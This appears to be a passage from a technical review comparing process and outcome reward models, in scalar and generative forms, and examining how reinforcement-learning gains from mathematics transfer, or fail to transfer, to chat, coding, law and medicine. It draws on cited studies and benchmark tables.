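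Finding the exact error remains difficult even with such labels. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) trained a process reward model on 67,337 of these solutions and tested it on 8,360 others. The model succeeded on 77.1% of the solutions that contained an error but recognised only 36.4% of the sound ones as sound. Errors in the test labels may account for some of these false alarms. A reward model trained only on final answers did almost as well, with 75.6% and 33.1%.

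### Four kinds of reward model

That near-tie leaves it unclear whether step labels are worth having outside mathematics. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared outcome and process reward models, each in a scalar and a generative version. They trained all four on Zeng and colleagues' data, starting from the same 14-billion-parameter model. The generative versions write ten checks of each solution and score it by the average probability of "Yes" across those checks.

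The table gives the percentage of MMLU-Pro questions answered correctly with best-of-16. The last column is the average over five models of 3 to 70 billion parameters that wrote the solutions.

| Method | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 50.3 | 65.9 | 53.2 |
| Majority vote | 57.5 | 72.0 | 59.1 |
| Scalar outcome | 64.9 | 72.2 | 65.6 |
| Scalar process | 64.9 | 72.6 | 65.4 |
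| Generative outcome | 70.0 | 76.0 | 69.2 |
| Generative process | 64.3 | 73.8 | 65.5 |
| Perfect choice | 85.9 | 90.2 | 83.5 |

The generative outcome model was the best with every writer, and Lee and colleagues found no subject in which it was notably worse than the others. They call the generative process model "not competitive", but it matched the two scalar models on average with 16 solutions and was about a point behind them with eight. In mathematics, where the researchers trained on PRM800K's human labels, the scalar process model had beaten the scalar outcome model, as earlier work would suggest.

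The researchers also took the reward models trained on MMLU-Pro and tested them on separate medical and legal exams, where both generative models did much better than the scalar ones. The generative models also did better with little training data. When the researchers trained a separate reward model for each subject, the scalar models lost much of their accuracy, while the generative ones lost little or improved.

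Some of the generative models' advantage may come from training on checks written by QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, whereas the scalar models were trained only on labels. A 14-billion-parameter model that reasons before its verdict may also be solving the problem itself and then looking for a solution that matches its answer. That would still be useful, but it is closer to solving than to judging. Comparing the reward model's choices with its own answers would help to distinguish solving from judging. The generative outcome model also took about 114 times as long per solution as a scalar one.

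### Long solutions and noisy labels

Lee and colleagues give two reasons why process reward models lose their advantage outside mathematics. One is that solutions to harder questions are longer, which gives the model more chances to reject a correct step. If a process reward model wrongly rejects 3% of correct steps, independently of one another, it will accept every step of a correct five-step solution 86% of the time, but every step of a correct 20-step solution only 54% of the time. An outcome reward model scores the whole solution once, regardless of its length.

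The researchers prove that a process reward model's error grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an outcome model's error stays below a fixed limit. The claim about outcome models nearly assumes its conclusion, because the proof requires the random part of their error to be bounded at every length. The experiments are more informative, and they show that process models became considerably less accurate than outcome models as solutions got longer. In subjects with longer solutions, the generative process model tended to improve less on a majority vote (a correlation of −0.61). For the scalar process model the correlation was only −0.06, so length doesn't explain which subjects were difficult for it.

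Long solutions also give a writer more chances to make a mistake and then correct it. In a human-labeled mathematics test set, 15.3% of solutions contained a wrong step but reached the right answer. Process reward models did especially badly on these solutions, and the larger models did worse than the smaller ones. This is partly because process reward models learn to treat everything after the first error as wrong, but were scored here on final answers.

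The other reason is label noise. When Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of PRM800K's step labels, the scalar process model got much worse, but the generative one held up well. Random noise therefore can't account for the generative model's poor results in other fields. The researchers attribute those to how they selected its training examples. They kept a written check only if its verdicts matched the labels, which seldom happened for long solutions. Only 28% of the solutions passed this filter, and these were unusually short. For the generative outcome model, 51% passed.

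Two attempts to fix the problem had little effect. Relabelling with a stronger model raised the scalar process model's best-of-16 accuracy from 65.6% to 66.6% and the generative process model's from 64.3% to 64.8%. A looser filter kept 45.5% of the solutions and removed about a third of the mismatch in length, but raised the generative model's accuracy by only about half a point. Length and noise probably both contribute to the problem, but neither fix came close to closing the gap with the generative outcome model.

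### Training policies on chat or on mathematics

Trained policies also provide evidence on transfer. *Where and What to Reward?* used PPO to train a four-billion-parameter Qwen base model on 5,000 prompts at a time, which were competition mathematics, questions with known answers from a mixture of subjects, or ordinary chat requests. The reward came either from a verifier or from an eight-billion-parameter reward model that never saw a reference answer.

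| Prompts and reward | MATH-500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Mixed subjects, verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mixed subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
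| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on chat prompts with the reward model nearly matched training on mathematics prompts with the verifier on MATH-500, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics. Training with the verifier kept a small lead on AIME, the hardest mathematics test. The gap between the two methods was large on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, which test open-ended requests with another language model as the judge. That gap persisted when the researchers corrected for length and formatting or used a different judge.

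These results don't show that a reward model trained on chat can judge mathematics, because this reward model learned from broad preference data and only the policy's training prompts were chat. Random rewards might also have raised this Qwen model's MATH-500 score, but the researchers didn't test this. When they repeated four of the runs on a three-billion-parameter Llama model, its MATH-500 score started at 43.6 and ended between 42.6 and 47.8. Chat and mathematics training gave similar results on Llama mainly because neither changed the score much.

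The result for open-ended requests is better supported. The Llama model had already received instruction training, and with a verifier its Arena-Hard score stayed between 25.0 and 27.2, compared with 26.0 at the start. The reward model raised it to 31.4 with mathematics prompts and 45.9 with chat prompts. A verifier did raise the Qwen model's AlpacaEval score from 4.3 to 29.9 with mathematics prompts alone, but this was a base model with no instruction training, and almost any training might have taught it to answer a request properly. A verifier that checks only the final answer can't reward tone, relevance or completeness, and a reward model can do so only if the prompts allow answers to differ in those ways.

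*G3PO* (2026) also reports that neither a verifier nor a learned reward was consistently better across seven mathematics benchmarks. The verifier did slightly better on the easier ones, while the learned reward matched or beat it on some of the harder ones. The pattern on AIME in the Qwen experiment was the reverse, so it is not yet clear which reward suits harder problems. A method that used both rewards did better than either alone on all seven benchmarks.

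### When training in one field lowers scores in another

Other studies found that policies can lose skills outside the field they train on. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained seven-billion-parameter Qwen models with verifiable rewards. Training the base model on mathematics problems lowered its average score on two coding tests from 67.5% to 60.6%. Training it on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, lowered the average to 29.6%. Both, however, improved its scores on logic puzzles.

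After training on mathematics problems, the base model's score on HumanEval rose from 70.1% to 82.0%, while its score on MBPP fell from 64.8% to 39.2%. Li and colleagues suggest that mathematics and coding call for different reasoning, but that doesn't fit these results well, because a loss of reasoning ability should have affected both scores. The model may instead have lost the ability to follow the expected format, since the MBPP prompts contained three worked examples and the HumanEval prompts had none. Li and colleagues also found that a mismatch between training and test templates severely lowers scores. After Countdown training, an instruction-tuned version of the model lost only about 2 points on the coding average, compared with 38 for the base model. The instruction-tuned version still lost 7 points after training on mathematics problems, so format may not be the whole explanation.

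Mathematics training didn't always transfer within mathematics either. The base model trained on mathematics problems solved almost no Countdown puzzles, apparently because it failed to use every number exactly once.

*Breaking Barriers* compared 18 published models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. The models trained on mathematics, code or both gained an average of 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in code, but lost 0.3 on tests of knowledge-heavy fields (medicine, law, finance and fact-checking). The researchers then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems from one area at a time. Training on mathematics improved its results in mathematics and code but lowered them in the knowledge-heavy fields.

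Distance from mathematics can't be the main obstacle to transferring skills to law and medicine, because the model trained on a mixture of knowledge-heavy subjects also got worse in those fields, while improving in mathematics. The researchers attribute this to the lack of a common pattern of reasoning across knowledge-heavy fields. They cite a finance model whose accuracy fell from 3.3% to 1.3% on PubMedQA, a medical test with three possible answers. Guessing would give about 33%, so both figures probably reflect answers that the scoring program couldn't read.

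*When Domains Interact* found that science fell between the two extremes. Training on other subjects raised a policy's score on graduate-level science questions, but less readily than it raised scores in mathematics.

### What each explanation predicts for a new field

On one view, transfer depends on shared reasoning steps. If so, a mathematics reward model used to judge tax advice should catch errors in calculation and miss most others, and labels from any field with plenty of calculation should help. Zeng and colleagues' results in physics and chemistry fit this view, as do those in history and philosophy, where the mathematics models added almost nothing. Their engineering results fit less well, because engineering also involves calculation but the gains ranged from −1.0 to 1.5 points. The similarity measure in *Breaking Barriers* can't explain why the policies gained in only one direction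 between law and mathematics, because it gives the same distance both ways.

Another view is that a reward model can judge a field only if its base model already knows the subject. If so, the choice of base model should matter more for tax advice than the choice of training labels. LlamaPRM800K and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM were both trained on PRM800K, but only the Qwen model started from a mathematics specialist, so comparing them gives a rough test. The Qwen model added more points than the Llama model in mathematics (4.8 against 3.0) but fewer in the subjects furthest from mathematics (0.4 against 0.9). Zeng and colleagues also found that their multi-domain data worked less well on the Qwen model. These differences are small, but they are consistent with this view, as is the generative models' ability to learn a subject from little data.

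VersaPRM's jump in law may come from learning what counts as an error in that field. Knowledge alone doesn't explain it, because VersaPRM has the same base model as LlamaPRM800K and can't have learned much law from solutions to 500 law questions. One question in the dataset is whether a court should admit a neighbour's testimony that an injured man "always crosses the street outside the crosswalk". Evidence of habit is admissible, so the answer depends on whether frequent behaviour is regular enough to be a habit in law. Checking a solution for contradictions can't settle that, since each step can follow from the one before and the solution can still be wrong about what counts as a habit.

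On this view, the tax developer needs labels from tax work even with a knowledgeable base model, but perhaps not many. Whether a right answer is enough can also depend on the field. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, argues that in medicine a correct answer reached by flawed reasoning can still harm a patient, so a reward has to assess the reasoning as well. Lee and colleagues' tests count a lucky guess as a success, so their ranking might change if experts marked the reasoning.

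The evidence for this view is also incomplete. VersaPRM added only a little over two points in health and in economics, although it had about as many training questions in each as in law. Part of its success in law could come from learning which kinds of answer option tend to be right in MMLU-Pro. Testing VersaPRM on the legal exam in Lee and colleagues' study would help to rule this out.

For a field with an answer key, a few hundred questions from that field seem more worth collecting than additional mathematics labels. Tax advice often has no answer key, so the developer would need experts to label the errors or write down what counts as an error.
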